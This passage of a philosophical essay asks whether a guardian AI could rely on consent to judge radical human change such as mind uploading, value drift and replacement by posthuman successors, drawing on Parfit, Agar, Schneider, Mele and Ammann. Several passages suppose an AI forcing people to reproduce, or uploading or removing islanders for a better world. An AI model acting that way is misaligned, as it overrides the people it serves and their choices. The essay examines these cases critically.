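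The calculation makes the strong assumptions that values can be measured in percentages, that every change removes the same share of whatever is left, and that lost values never return. People probably protect some commitments more firmly than others. If 60% of Ana's values never changed and the rest eroded by 5% with each change, she would still have about 74% of the original total after 20 changes. The calculation also counts giving up a value as a loss, even if Ana did so because she had learned that it rested on a mistake.

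In *Mahatma Armstrong*, a 2013 forum post, Armstrong imagines his values drifting through a series of changes, none of which he could easily recognise as a mistake. The post criticises coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. His imagined self starts by wanting to be more altruistic. Later versions extend their concern to animals, then to all living things, and then to objects, because each boundary looks arbitrary to the version that reaches it. The seventh version notices that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

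Armstrong claims only that this could happen. He gives the seventh version's values no credit for having grown out of his own, since torture could also lead him to accept almost any values. This conflicts with the spirit of the recursive rule, under which what matters is having the right origin. But a defender can reply that the seventh Armstrong might count as a person the AI must protect without being someone whose plans it should carry out.

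### The murder pill and limits set in advance

Scott Alexander, a blogger, gives a shorter version of the problem in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Gandhi would refuse a million dollars to take a pill that made him a murderer, because he doesn't want anyone to die. But he would accept the money for a pill that made him only 1% less reluctant to kill, since a 99% Gandhi is still a pacifist and he could give the money to charity.

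Perhaps the original Gandhi would take five pills and then stop. But the choice to take a sixth is made by the 95% Gandhi, who cares slightly less about pacifism and can tolerate 90%. If every Gandhi accepts a successor five points less pacifist than himself, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people. Nobody forced or deceived him, and he still counts under the recursive rule.

Alexander replies that Gandhi can bind himself before he starts. He might swear an oath to stop at five pills. If he doubts he will keep it, he can give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. He then gets five million dollars and remains a 95% pacifist. The number five is fairly arbitrary, but it works as long as he treats it as the limit.

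Commenters on Armstrong's post suggested similar limits. One was to let the first self veto any change after seeing where it would eventually lead. The commenter who described this veto noted that a committed racist would never approve a future self who had stopped being racist. He suggested capping the number of steps at two or three instead. If each step preserved 95% of the previous values, three steps would preserve about 86% of the original ones, which leaves room for some moral growth but perhaps not enough for the racist to stop being racist.

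If a guardian AI treated Ana's limit as a condition of counting as human, she would lose its protection by going one step past the limit, and she would be in the same position as the surgeon's victim. The limit should therefore block the next change without affecting whether she counts as human. Ana should also set the limit herself, so that it rests on her agreement, which a uniform limit from the AI's developers would not.

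The friend is still in an awkward position, because the 95% Gandhi may calmly and sincerely ask for his possessions back. He may even want to set a new limit of his own at 90%. Giving in would make the original limit useless, but refusing would override the present wishes of a man who counts in order to honour those of a man who no longer exists in quite the same form. An AI holding Ana's limit would face the same request, and the recursive rule gives no reason to prefer the Ana of 2026 to the Ana of 2056. Both count, and the later Ana knows more about what her changed life is like.

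## Does a free choice show that the person survived?

The recursive rule passes Ana's standing to her upload without asking whether the upload is Ana. That is convenient for deciding who counts, but an AI with orders to keep people alive also has to care whether Ana is still alive. Choice and survival can come apart in either direction:

| | The person continues | The person does not continue |
|---|---|---|
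| The person chose the change | Ana signs, and she wakes as an upload | Ana signs and dies, and a new mind wakes with her memories |
| The person did not choose it | Kidnappers upload a man, and he wakes and comes to like it | Kidnappers upload a man and he dies, and a new mind wakes with his memories |

Ana passes both a test of choice and a test of survival if she chose the change and lives through it, and the kidnapped man fails both if he did neither. The tests give different results in the other two cases, and an AI might be unable to tell which case it was looking at. The uploads in the right-hand column remember the person's childhood, answer to the person's name and report that the procedure worked, just as those in the left-hand column do.

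### Ana signs and dies

In an excerpt from her book *Artificial You* published in Nautilus, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it. If microchips can't support consciousness, she says, a person who replaces the conscious parts of her brain with chips becomes what philosophers call a zombie, which behaves as she did but feels nothing. Even if chips can support it, enough changes might leave somebody else in her place.

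The second danger depends on what a person is. If Ana is a pattern of memories and mental habits, she can move to a computer as long as the pattern moves intact. If she is her living brain, she dies when the technicians slice it. On a third view there is no self, so there is nobody to survive or die. Schneider notes that someone who holds this view might still upload, perhaps to add intelligence to the universe.

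Her main example comes from *Mindscan*, a novel by Robert Sawyer. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour, and a company offers to transfer his mind into an android. He happily signs legal agreements that give the android his possessions. He lies down in the scanner expecting to wake up cured, and then hears the doctor say that he can come out now. He still has the tumour, he has signed away his legal identity, and he will spend the rest of his life in a colony on the moon with the other originals.

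Jake's consent would pass any legal check, but he did not get what he thought he had agreed to. Schneider concludes that sharing Jake's pattern isn't enough to make the android Jake, because the man on the moon shares it too and they can't both be him. She considers adding a requirement that a person follow one continuous path through space and time. Jake follows such a path to the moon and the android does not. By that standard, the android is someone else, and no upload is the person who was scanned.

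The story proves less about Ana, because her procedure destroys her brain. Jake's case shows that a copy isn't the original when the original is still alive. To reach the same conclusion when the original brain is gone, Schneider needs the extra requirement, which someone who thinks of herself as a pattern can reject.

Jake's mistake is also a problem for the consent test. Ana agreed to go on living as an upload, but if uploading kills, nobody could give her that. Perhaps her agreement was void because she misunderstood the offer. But then the AI has to know whether uploading kills before it can say whether she consented, and the test was supposed to avoid that question.

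A defender would do better to let Ana consent to a gamble. The firm could tell her that philosophers disagree about whether she will wake up and that no experiment can settle the question beforehand, then ask whether she still wants to go ahead. If she says yes, her consent is valid whether or not she wakes up, but it doesn't change the odds that she will.

### Is it a good gamble?

In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Nicholas Agar (2011) argues that no rational person would choose to upload their mind to a computer. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to do this and become vastly more intelligent. Agar contrasts him with the philosopher John Searle, who denies that computers can think. Searle imagines himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese by looking up the symbols in an English rule book. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand them. Searle believes a computer is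 in the same position. If he is right, an upload has no conscious thoughts.

Agar asks readers only to admit that Searle might be right. Someone who is 80% sure that computers can think should allow a 20% chance that uploading is death, and Agar holds that a risk of 20% or less is enough to make uploading irrational. People who refuse keep their lives and can still have enhancements that leave the brain intact. He adds that medicine may have made biological lives extremely long by the time uploading is possible, so few candidates would be dying people with little to lose.

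In a hypothetical case where Ana can expect 1,000 more good years in her body and uploading carries a 20% risk of death, life as an upload would have to be worth more than 1,250 of those years to justify the risk (0.8 × 1,250 = 1,000). For a patient with six months left and the same risk, it would have to be worth more than seven and a half months. Agar's conclusion therefore depends on how much better an upload's life would be, and Kurzweil expects it to be enormously better.

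*Searle's Wager*, a reply to Agar, objects that nobody can live by a rule against doing anything that might lead to death, because too many actions would break it. This objection works against Agar's boldest claim, that uploading is irrational for anyone who isn't certain Kurzweil is right. It works less well against his claim about a 20% risk of death, which is far higher than the risk of crossing a road. Agar also accepts that a tiny probability of death might not be enough to make uploading irrational.

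This advice is for Ana, and an adult may be entitled to take a bad bet. The bet is more worrying when everyone takes it. Whether computers can be conscious has the same answer for everyone, so on Agar's figures there is an 80% chance that everyone lives and a 20% chance that nobody does. If eight billion people each ran a separate 20% risk instead, about 1.6 billion would die and the rest would live. Each person could knowingly accept the risk to herself without ever considering whether humanity should run the risk of losing everyone.

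### The man who woke up happy

Suppose the kidnapped man says, after a year as an upload, that he would never go back. His contentment does not excuse the kidnappers, who had no permission when they acted. If an AI treated later approval as consent, anyone could upload people by force as long as those people were grateful afterward.

His contentment does not show that he survived, either. David Chalmers has predicted that if people replace their brains gradually, most of those around them will come to see it as survival, because it would be unnatural to believe that their friends and families were dying. In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Ralph Stefan Weir (2024) repeats Schneider and Joseph Corabi's objection that friends and family would respond in the same way to a replica they couldn't tell from the original. The replica would presumably be just as convinced that the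 person had survived.

If the man survived, then survival doesn't require consent, and an AI can protect him regardless of his choices, because he is still there. If he didn't survive, somebody else is there, and that person may be able to suffer.

### Could Ana's choice settle whether she survives?

A defender of the consent test might hope that survival is partly up to the person. The philosopher Derek Parfit's work suggests how this could be true, and Weir uses the same work to present a dilemma for transhumanists.

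Parfit contrasted two views of identity. On the intuitive view, being the same person is a fact beyond having the same memories, character or brain. So if surgeons replace half of Ana's brain with silicon, either she wakes up afterwards or someone else does, with nothing in between. Parfit thought this view could be true only if people had something like an indivisible soul, and he didn't believe they did.

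On the revisionary view, which he accepted, a person survives in the way a nation does. Once historians know which of England's people, institutions and customs remained after 1066, there may be no further fact about whether it was the same nation. They need only decide how much continuity to require, and any answer will be partly arbitrary.

Parfit argued that if the revisionary view is right, survival is not what matters. Suppose that Ana would survive if technicians ran her mind on one computer. If they also start a second copy, the two uploads can't both be Ana, because they are different individuals, and neither has a better claim to be her. So neither is Ana, and she no longer exists. Yet it would be absurd for her to welcome one upload but dread two as she would dread death, because the second procedure includes everything that was good about the first. Parfit concluded that she has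 reason to care about the continuity of her mental life rather than about whether the result is her. He also thought this continuity deserved less concern than people usually have for their own survival, and less still as it weakens.

Weir's dilemma is that transhumanists need both views at once. They want to upload so that they themselves can escape death, which makes most sense on the intuitive view. But they expect uploading to work because they hold the revisionary view that a person is a pattern that can move to a computer.

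One response is to accept the revisionary view and insist that survival still matters. Ernest Sosa argues that a person who loves cubes, and learns that they are just six-sided solids with square faces, should start to love those solids. Weir replies with the example of a person who values amethyst because she believes it magically prevents drunkenness. If she learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, she has good reason to value it less. Which analogy fits depends on whether people want something from survival that a mere pattern could not give them. Weir thinks they do, and says he would rather live on through children and philosophy articles than through a replica.

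Chalmers offers an argument that could help people who hold the intuitive view. He argues that a person would survive having 1% of her brain replaced with silicon, since people constantly lose small amounts to ordinary cell death. Each further 1% is the same kind of step, so she should survive them all. Weir replies that he could probably survive with a Lego brick in place of 1% of his brain, but not with a brain made entirely of Lego. Silicon that does a neuron's job is clearly a better replacement than Lego, but this supports Chalmers's argument only if doing the same job is what keeps a person in existence, which is what he was trying to prove.

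The revisionary view gives the consent test some support. If the line between surviving and not surviving is partly arbitrary, perhaps Ana should draw it, and her choice would then help determine whether she survived. But on this view, whether she survived matters much less than she supposed. If the intuitive view is right, it matters as much as she supposed, but her consent can't affect whether she survived.

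Some transhumanists hope that a superintelligent AI will work out which procedures people survive. Weir doubts it, because on the intuitive view no amount of information about brains and memories can show whether someone survived. His argument gives both sides a reason to be cautious. Those who value continuity should want to keep as much of it as they can, while those who believe survival depends on a further fact should avoid large changes, since that fact might no longer hold afterward.

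### When everyone chooses

Applying the same table to a species requires defining what it means for a species to continue. In an article for Salon (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out forever, from final extinction, in which it dies out and also leaves no successors. If all eight billion people upload and nobody has biological children again, terminal extinction has occurred. It is also final extinction unless the uploads count as successors, which is doubtful if they feel nothing.

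Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, accuses some technologists of exploiting this ambiguity. They say they oppose human extinction, but they define "humanity" to include whatever posthuman descendants people might have. By that definition, *Homo sapiens* could disappear next year without humanity going extinct. The recursive rule is open to the same suspicion because it also allows humanity to outlast *Homo sapiens*. Its defenders can reply that the rule allows this only when the people concerned chose the change, a condition missing from the definition Torres attacks.

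Torres also distinguishes going extinct (the process of dying out) from being extinct (the state of the world afterwards). If only the process can be bad, extinction is bad because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, and nothing bad would happen if everyone freely decided not to have children and lived out their lives in comfort. Torres broadly accepts this view. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, disagreed. He saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but he thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

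Parfit gave an argument for Sgidwick's side. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1% could have had descendants for millions of years. Most people think the opposite. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people would live over another ten million years if the population stayed steady and each life lasted a century. By that count, a unanimous decision by eight billion people would include about 0.0016% of those with a stake in it. But Torres's side denies that people who will never exist can have a stake in anything.

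If everyone uploads expecting to wake up and nobody does, both sides should be alarmed. Torres's view does not make this outcome less alarming, because eight billion people who wanted to live would have died early by mistake. Their agreement to upload would show that nobody forced them, but they would not have agreed to die.

The views differ when people know what they are choosing. If everyone decides not to have children, an AI that shares Sidgwick's view would expect an enormous loss and might conclude that it should force people to reproduce. Someone could agree with Sidgwick that this extinction would be a catastrophe and still deny that an AI may use force to prevent it. The AI would then need separate rules for what counts as a catastrophe and what it may do to prevent one.

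### Losing something valuable by choice

Some philosophers would judge a transformed humanity mainly by what it had gained or lost. Agar accepts moderate enhancement and rejects radical enhancement in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), which Blackford (2021) examines in detail in *Destiny and Desire*. Moderate enhancement raises people's abilities to about the level of the best humans today, such as elite athletes. Radical enhancement goes far beyond that, for example by enabling people to run as fast as a cheetah.

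Agar's case depends on what he calls species relativism, the view that members of one species may rightly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. A radical enhancement could give people more of one thing they want and less of others. Agar worries, for example, that people who might live for thousands of years would become more afraid of death and less attached to the people and causes they now love.

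If the enhanced Ana says that she regrets nothing, she is judging by standards that the enhancement gave her, and the Ana who is still deciding has no obvious reason to adopt them. Her free choice shows that she wanted the change, but she could still have been wrong to want it. If everyone made that mistake, some of the things people now value most could disappear, and there might be nobody left who could miss them.

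Blackford doubts that humans share enough values to support this. He adds that wanting to escape human limits may be a common human desire. He also thinks the biological idea of a species, on which Agar relies, adds little to the argument. Agar expects radically enhanced people to stop having children with everyone else and so become a separate species. Blackford replies that very long-lived people might go on having children with ordinary humans, and that Agar's worries about love and fear would still apply to them.

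Still, Blackford agrees that people can only decide by the values they have now, and he favours small steps over sudden ones. Agar's argument is most persuasive as advice to someone considering an enhancement. To make it a rule for a guardian AI, someone would have to list the human goods that matter and let the AI stop people from giving them up.

### Making way for something better

Other people would welcome artificial successors, and some of their arguments give human consent little role. Torres, a fierce critic of this view, quotes several of them. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, describes digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that the resources that support humans could one day give artificial creatures better lives, and that people should then engineer their own extinction.

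Torres puts Yudkowsky in the same group, but Yudkowsky's quoted statement is much more guarded. He says he would sacrifice humanity only if that were the one reliable way to bring about superintelligences that care about each other and enjoy their lives. Daniel Faggella, a market researcher who promotes the idea of a "worthy successor", refers to people's preferences when he defines it as an intelligence so valuable that they would gladly prefer it to be in control.

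In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, the philosopher Jon Rueda builds a strong argument for replacing humanity with posthumans and then rejects it. He starts with Julian Savulescu's principle that parents who are going to have a child should have the one with the best prospects of a good life. Applied to humanity as a whole, the principle suggests that people should create whichever successors would live best. If posthumans would have much better lives, and an impartial person gives no extra weight to her own species, humanity should make way for them.

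In an invented example, eight billion humans with a welfare of 50 each have a total of 400 billion, while five billion posthumans with a welfare of 100 each have 500 billion. The smaller population therefore has more total welfare. Rueda adds that, under this argument, dying out would be a duty rather than an act of unusual generosity.

The step from parents to humanity is questionable. Savulescu's principle is about which child parents should have, and does not require them to give up their own lives for the child. It also leaves the decision to the parents, whereas humanity consists of billions of people who disagree. Rueda raises this second difficulty himself. Large parts of the population would probably refuse to go along, so the real transition would be nothing like an orderly exchange, and the harm it caused would matter morally.

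Someone who believes in consent will want refusal to be more than one consideration against a change, because a large enough gain can outweigh such a consideration, as in the case of Goertzel's villagers. Without asking the islanders, an AI that accepted the replacement argument might upload them or clear them away, and one that accepted Agar's argument might forbid them to upload.

### Requiring both

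A combined test would require both a free choice and a minimum result. If the minimum is that the person continues to exist, only the first cell of the table passes. If it is only that whoever wakes up is conscious, Ana's case also passes even though she died, as long as she agreed to the procedure and a conscious replica replaced her.

Either version rules out the kidnappers, and an AI that replaces people for the sake of a better world. Both also rule out the peaceful, voluntary migration into unconscious machines that the consent test alone would allow. (Neither deals with people who survive but give up the power to choose again.)

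Before a change, the AI needs both halves of the test, consent and self-direction, to decide whether to allow it. Afterwards, it should use only self-direction to decide whom to protect. Otherwise, the kidnapped man would lose the AI's protection because of a crime against him.

The combined test still requires a definition of a continuing person or of a conscious mind, though not of the species. Suppose a person must keep at least half of her original values to pass. If each change removes 5% of Ana's remaining original values, she passes after the thirteenth change with 51% and fails after the fourteenth with 49%, even though she chose both equally freely. The AI is again enforcing a threshold, like the one that stopped Ana's neuron replacement in month 51.

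Using consciousness as the standard would still leave uncertainty. Agar notes that even Kurzweil concedes that objective measurement can't fully settle questions about it. An AI would have to estimate the chance that uploads are conscious and then decide how much risk to accept. Finneron-Burns argues that definitions of humanity reflect somebody's values, and the choice of minimum would too. Someone who values memory most would set a different minimum from someone who values kindness most.

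If Ana sets the minimum for herself, she can set it low enough to allow her upload, and the second half of the test adds little to the first. If the AI's developers set it, they may overrule an adult who understands the gamble and wants to take it. They could compromise by letting her decide but applying a stricter minimum to changes that most of humanity is about to make at once. A shared mistake about consciousness in that case could leave nobody alive. Ana could then upload this year, but the AI might tell millions of others to wait, even if they had thought about it as carefully as she had.

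## What makes a choice free enough to count?

The consent test and the combined test both accept Ana's upload only if she chose it freely, so an AI applying either one needs a standard for free choice. The most developed standard comes from medicine, where doctors regularly have to decide whether a patient's consent is good enough to act on.

### What doctors ask for

Doctors did not always ask for their patients' consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* quotes an ancient Greek medical text that advises doctors to "conceal most things from the patient". During the twentieth century, doctors largely replaced this approach with informed consent, under which a capable adult can refuse a serious operation even if every doctor recommends it.

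In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, the philosophers Hawkins and Charland (2008) give the checklist that many health professionals use:

- **Capacity:** the patient is able to make this decision.
- **Disclosure:** someone has told her the relevant facts.
- **Understanding:** she has understood them.
- **Voluntariness:** she accepts or refuses of her own free will.

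Clinicians assess capacity by checking for four abilities. The patient must be able to communicate a choice, which some people cannot do after a stroke though their minds are active. She must be able to understand the facts and to reason about them, for example by weighing risks against benefits. She must also appreciate the facts, which at a minimum means believing that they apply to her. Hawkins and Charland describe an elderly woman who understood what her surgeons had said without appreciating it. She could repeat that they wanted to amputate her gangrenous feet, but she kept talking about what she would do once her feet had healed.

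### Ana's decision by medical standards

Ana can say yes, so she can communicate a choice. The firm can tell her that its technicians will slice her brain and that nobody knows whether she will wake up. Doctors generally accept that a patient can give informed consent to a treatment with side effects that are still unknown, so the firm can meet the disclosure requirement by admitting what it doesn't know.

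The legal standard determines what else the firm must tell Ana. One standard requires doctors to disclose what doctors customarily disclose, which is little help when uploading has no established profession. Another requires them to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. A third requires them to disclose what this particular patient would want to know, given her values. Under that standard, if Ana dreads being copied, the firm would have to explain how it stores its backups.

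Ana could probably pass a quiz on all this. Many volunteers in medical trials could not pass one on their own trial, because they overestimate the benefits or don't understand that they may receive a placebo. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person giving it has not understood everything the other party ought to disclose. Other philosophers think that understanding is the whole purpose of disclosure, and that a doctor who notices a patient's confusion should at least explain again.

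Appreciation is the first requirement that is hard for Ana to meet. She believes that the scanner will destroy her brain, so she meets the minimal version. But some theorists also want patients to appreciate what it would feel like to live with each outcome, and Ana can't know what it is like to be an upload. Hawkins and Charland point out that most people predict their future feelings badly even in ordinary life. Doctors usually settle for less than this deeper appreciation, because requiring it would mean declaring many ordinary adults incapable. The AI has to choose between a weak standard that Ana meets easily and a strong one that perhaps nobody could meet before uploading.

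She has no trouble with the remaining requirements. She has weighed the risks for years, nobody is threatening her, and the firm isn't offering a prize so dazzling that she can't think straight. (Bruno's adviser and Chen's job prospects make their agreement harder to assess.)

### High stakes and strange choices

Some bioethicists think a patient needs more capacity to make a decision when a mistake would be worse. If a safe treatment would save her life, she might have enough capacity to accept it but not enough to refuse it. For Ana, accepting is the dangerous option, so the AI would require more capacity from her to accept than to refuse.

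Critics find it odd that someone's capacity should depend on the stakes. Hawkins and Charland illustrate the objection with a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. She is just as skilled when a place at chef school depends on the omelette as when only her breakfast does. But anyone relying on her might reasonably want better odds when more is at stake. An AI could accept that Ana's abilities don't change with the stakes and still ask for stronger evidence of them before an irreversible procedure.

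Doctors also try not to infer incapacity from the choice itself. A patient on long-term dialysis may decide that she would rather die than continue, and her doctors can't declare her incapable merely because they disagree. They look at how she reached the decision. The philosophers Charles Culver and Bernard Gert think doctors should sometimes consider the choice itself as well. They discuss a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy because it terrifies her, even though it helped her once before and is the one treatment likely to help. Her refusal is consistent with what she now cares about most, but Culver and Gert would still call her incompetent because most reasonable people would judge the choice irrational.

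This is the dispute between process tests and end-state tests, applied to one patient. Culver and Gert's approach would be risky for a guardian AI to use, because the AI could decide that anyone who wants her brain sliced must be confused. It would then never accept consent to uploading as valid, whatever Ana said.

The medical approach also has a gap. Clinicians developed the idea of capacity largely without philosophical theories of autonomy, and Hawkins and Charland leave open whether a competent decision is always autonomous. Bruno could communicate, understand, appreciate and reason perfectly well and still want to upload only because of his adviser.

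### Approving of one's own desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought freedom depended on how a person's desires fit together. An addict might crave a drug but want the craving not to move him. If he takes the drug anyway, Rostbøll explains, he can meaningfully say that he took it against his will, even though the craving was in his own head. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. By this standard, Ana acts freely if she wants to upload and wants that desire to be the one she acts on.

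The difficult case is a willing addict, who could not resist the drug but has no objection to taking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that strict versions of this view count such a person as self-governing. Someone else can also cause a person to approve of their own desires. Suppose a technician rewires Ana overnight so that she wants to upload, wholeheartedly approves of wanting it, and has no conflicting desires.

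Frankfurt accepted this kind of result, at least for moral responsibility. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes him as writing that when someone wholeheartedly backs a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". His only other condition was that the desire be reasonably well integrated with the rest of the person's mind.

Asking whether Ana approves of her approval would only raise the same question about that second approval, and so on. Frankfurt tried to stop the regress by appealing to a person's decisive commitments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he later appealed to satisfaction, meaning that the person feels no restlessness about her motives or resistance to them. But a skilled technician could produce that satisfaction too, so an AI using only Frankfurt's standard would have to accept the rewired Ana's signature.

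### Where a desire came from

John Christman argued that a desire's history does matter. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire:

1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance.
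3. Her self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

To apply this test to Bruno, an AI could ask how he would have reacted if he had known from the start that developers had rewarded his adviser for every client who agreed. His desire to upload fails if he would have ended the conversation, but it may pass if he would not have cared, since salespeople have always earned commission.

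But the adviser may have changed how Bruno reacts, so that he now shrugs at what he might have resented in January. Christman's second condition disqualifies this reaction only if something inhibited Bruno's reflection, and the adviser could have encouraged him to reflect for hours on reasons it had picked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) raises the worry that manipulation can distort people's judgements about themselves as much as their ordinary desires.

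Christman's original conditions also required a person to be rational only in reflecting on how the desire developed. A woman who formed a wish sensibly ten years ago might meet them even if she has since lost the ability to reconsider it. Mele reports that Christman wanted to require some rationality in the present as well. *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman's reply to Mele, widened the account from desires to values and character traits. An AI would need the wider version because an implant might leave Ana's particular wishes alone and alter the character that produces them.

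### Values replaced overnight

In the Social Trends Institute's *Manipulated Agents*, Alfred Mele describes two fathers who each take out a huge loan for a daughter's education. George has spent years becoming a good parent. Manny cared little about his daughter until last night, when alien scientists replaced his values with copies of George's while he slept. The two men are now in very similar states of mind, but Mele thinks only George deserves credit.

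Mele gives a set of conditions that together are enough to show that an action was not free, though he doesn't claim to define freedom. For years, the person's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing, and he was responsible for having those values. Then very recent manipulation, to which he did not consent and for which he was not responsible, suddenly and radically changed them and made the action attractive. Finally, either the person can't bring himself to do otherwise, or any values that would let him do otherwise also came from the manipulation.

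If a technician had turned Ana from a committed opponent of uploading into an enthusiast on Tuesday night, her signature on Wednesday could easily meet Mele's condition for an unfree choice. Bruno's does not meet it, because his old values never ruled out uploading and his adviser worked on him gradually. He might still be unfree for some other reason.

Mele's condition mentions consent, so it can't fully define consent. If Ana had asked the technician in March to make her keener on uploading, the condition would not count against her enthusiasm in June, and the AI would have to examine what she agreed to in March.

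Mele's hardest cases are beings with no past. He imagines "minutelings", cloned bodies that are not conscious until someone gives each one a copy of a real person's psychological profile, including false memories. Each lives for a minute at most. Mele takes no position on whether a minuteling is responsible for what it decides. If responsibility required some history of acting, nobody could be responsible for a first action, so he requires only the absence of a bad history.

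A newly started upload, which Mele does not discuss, is in much the same position if it is a new person rather than Ana. It remembers years of careful thought that Ana did. A rule that required a real history might make the AI wait before accepting this upload's consent to a further change, while Mele's rule would not.

Philosophers mostly agree that manipulated people seem unfree, but Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* describes a dispute about why. Many of those who think people can be free even if their choices have causes say manipulation damages a person's mental capacities. Their opponents say manipulated people lack ultimate control over what they do. The second explanation could make the consent test useless, because if every choice has causes beyond the chooser's control, Ana has no more ultimate control than Manny. The test can distinguish between them only if some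 choices with such causes are free.

### Choosing to obey

Frankfurt, Christman and Mele all allow people to choose almost anything, provided they choose it in the right way. Other philosophers think some choices are too self-abasing to be autonomous. One version requires people to form their desires and plans independently of others' control, so someone living under another person's command would not be autonomous, even if she had freely agreed to it. Another requires self-respect, because a woman who thinks her own judgement is worthless may only be repeating someone else's.

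These philosophers can explain why informed consent might not be enough when everyone on the island knowingly takes a drug that leaves them unable to object to anything. They could raise the same doubt about a merger in which Ana agreed to obey a group mind forever.

If a choice doesn't count as free when it leads to a life that is too submissive, someone has to decide which ways of life those are. Many nuns and soldiers choose to live under strict authority after long thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on autonomy in moral philosophy warns that such a requirement could limit autonomy to lives that a particular theorist finds acceptable. Some defenders reply that a modest version could rest on values that reasonable people share despite other disagreements. The AI would still have a view about what people may become, which the consent test was supposed to make unnecessary.

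### Three jazz lovers

In *1. Premise one*, Nora Ammann (2023), who writes about AI alignment, starts from the claim that values are malleable. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she argues that AI systems must neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. An AI that froze everyone's values in 2026 would therefore fail her test. One of her reasons, which comes from John Stuart Mill, is that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds.

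Ammann takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. A government can be legitimate and still govern badly. Similarly, she asks how a change in values came about rather than whether the new values are good. It is hard to judge the new values without taking sides, because the change also alters the standards the person uses to judge it. She allows that legitimacy may come in degrees and that some changes may be neither legitimate nor illegitimate.

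Her three examples all end with someone loving jazz. In one, Daniel is bored by jazz and falls asleep during a concert, but he suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, though he could give up at any point, and slowly comes to love the music.

Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love jazz. She may have gone to the first few meetings freely, but after that the cult exploits weaknesses in her psychology, and she can no longer direct what happens to her.

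Finley has no particular feelings about jazz until a recommender system, the software that picks videos for them, starts showing them many videos about it. Within weeks, Finley is obsessed. Unlike Daniel, they never set out to appreciate jazz, and the system serves its owner's profits more than Finley's curiosity. It may also encourage compulsive watching, which makes it harder for them to step back. But this is much milder than what the cult did to Elsa, and Ammann finds the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

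Ammann proposes that the difference lies in how far the person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. This is close to self-direction and can give a different answer from Christman's conditions. If Finley never resisted the videos even while paying full attention, that counts in their favour for Christman, but for Ammann it also matters whether Finley could have resisted.

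Her account favours the Ana who changes in stages over the Ana who goes straight to the scanner. With each implant, the first Ana can see how she is changing and decide whether to continue. The second has complete control until the technicians begin and none while they work. Afterward, she has whatever control the firm's computers allow her. (Ammann is discussing changes in values, so her account applies to an upload only as far as Ana's values change too.)

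Ammann concedes that self-determination does not settle every question of legitimacy, and wants to test the idea on parenting and education. Those are hard cases because parents shape a child's values long before the child can direct anything, yet few people would call all upbringing illegitimate. A commenter on her sequence rejected her starting point, arguing that people should not want their deepest values to change at all, and that most apparent value change is a change in the means to those values. On that view, any change to Ana's deepest values would be a loss, even one she had steered throughout.

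### Pills and bridges

A commenter on Ammann's post looked for a rule separating good changes to a person from bad ones. An iron rod through the skull can transform someone's personality, and nobody would call that legitimate. Perhaps that is because the rod intrudes on the brain. But antidepressants also enter the brain and change what people want, and the commenter did not want to condemn them. Perhaps the difference is that patients take antidepressants voluntarily.

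The commenter then imagined a depressed patient in whom the usual pill causes schizophrenia instead of relieving her depression. She took it voluntarily, but the change still seems illegitimate. Requiring people to approve the change in advance, not just the pill, would resolve her case but not that of Gandhi's murder pills. The commenter did not know whether Gandhi could legitimately bind a later self who objected.

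Ammann's account explains what went wrong for the patient, who chose the pill but couldn't steer or stop what it did to her. But a patient whose pill cured her depression might have had just as little control over its effects. If the AI condemns the first change only because the patient couldn't steer it, it has to condemn the second as well.

The commenter preferred an end-state test that would tolerate a very wide range of values and forbid anything outside it. Ammann replied that the boundaries would be hard to draw and that common sense about values has changed dramatically over the centuries.

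Another commenter compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. A person might want such a change now, and might still want it if she knew much more, even though she could not correct its course once it had begun. The commenter thought a change like this could be acceptable without being legitimate. Ana's upload is an example, because stopping with half her brain in slices would be worse than finishing or never starting.

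Ammann saw the appeal of this, because people are sometimes better off if they can commit themselves to finishing something. But she doubted whether there is a single better-informed version of a person to consult, and nobody knows what that version would accept. This is a general difficulty with hypothetical consent, which depends on what someone would agree to rather than what they have agreed to. Ammann accepted that her standard would normally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, but she thought that abandoning legitimacy risked something much worse.

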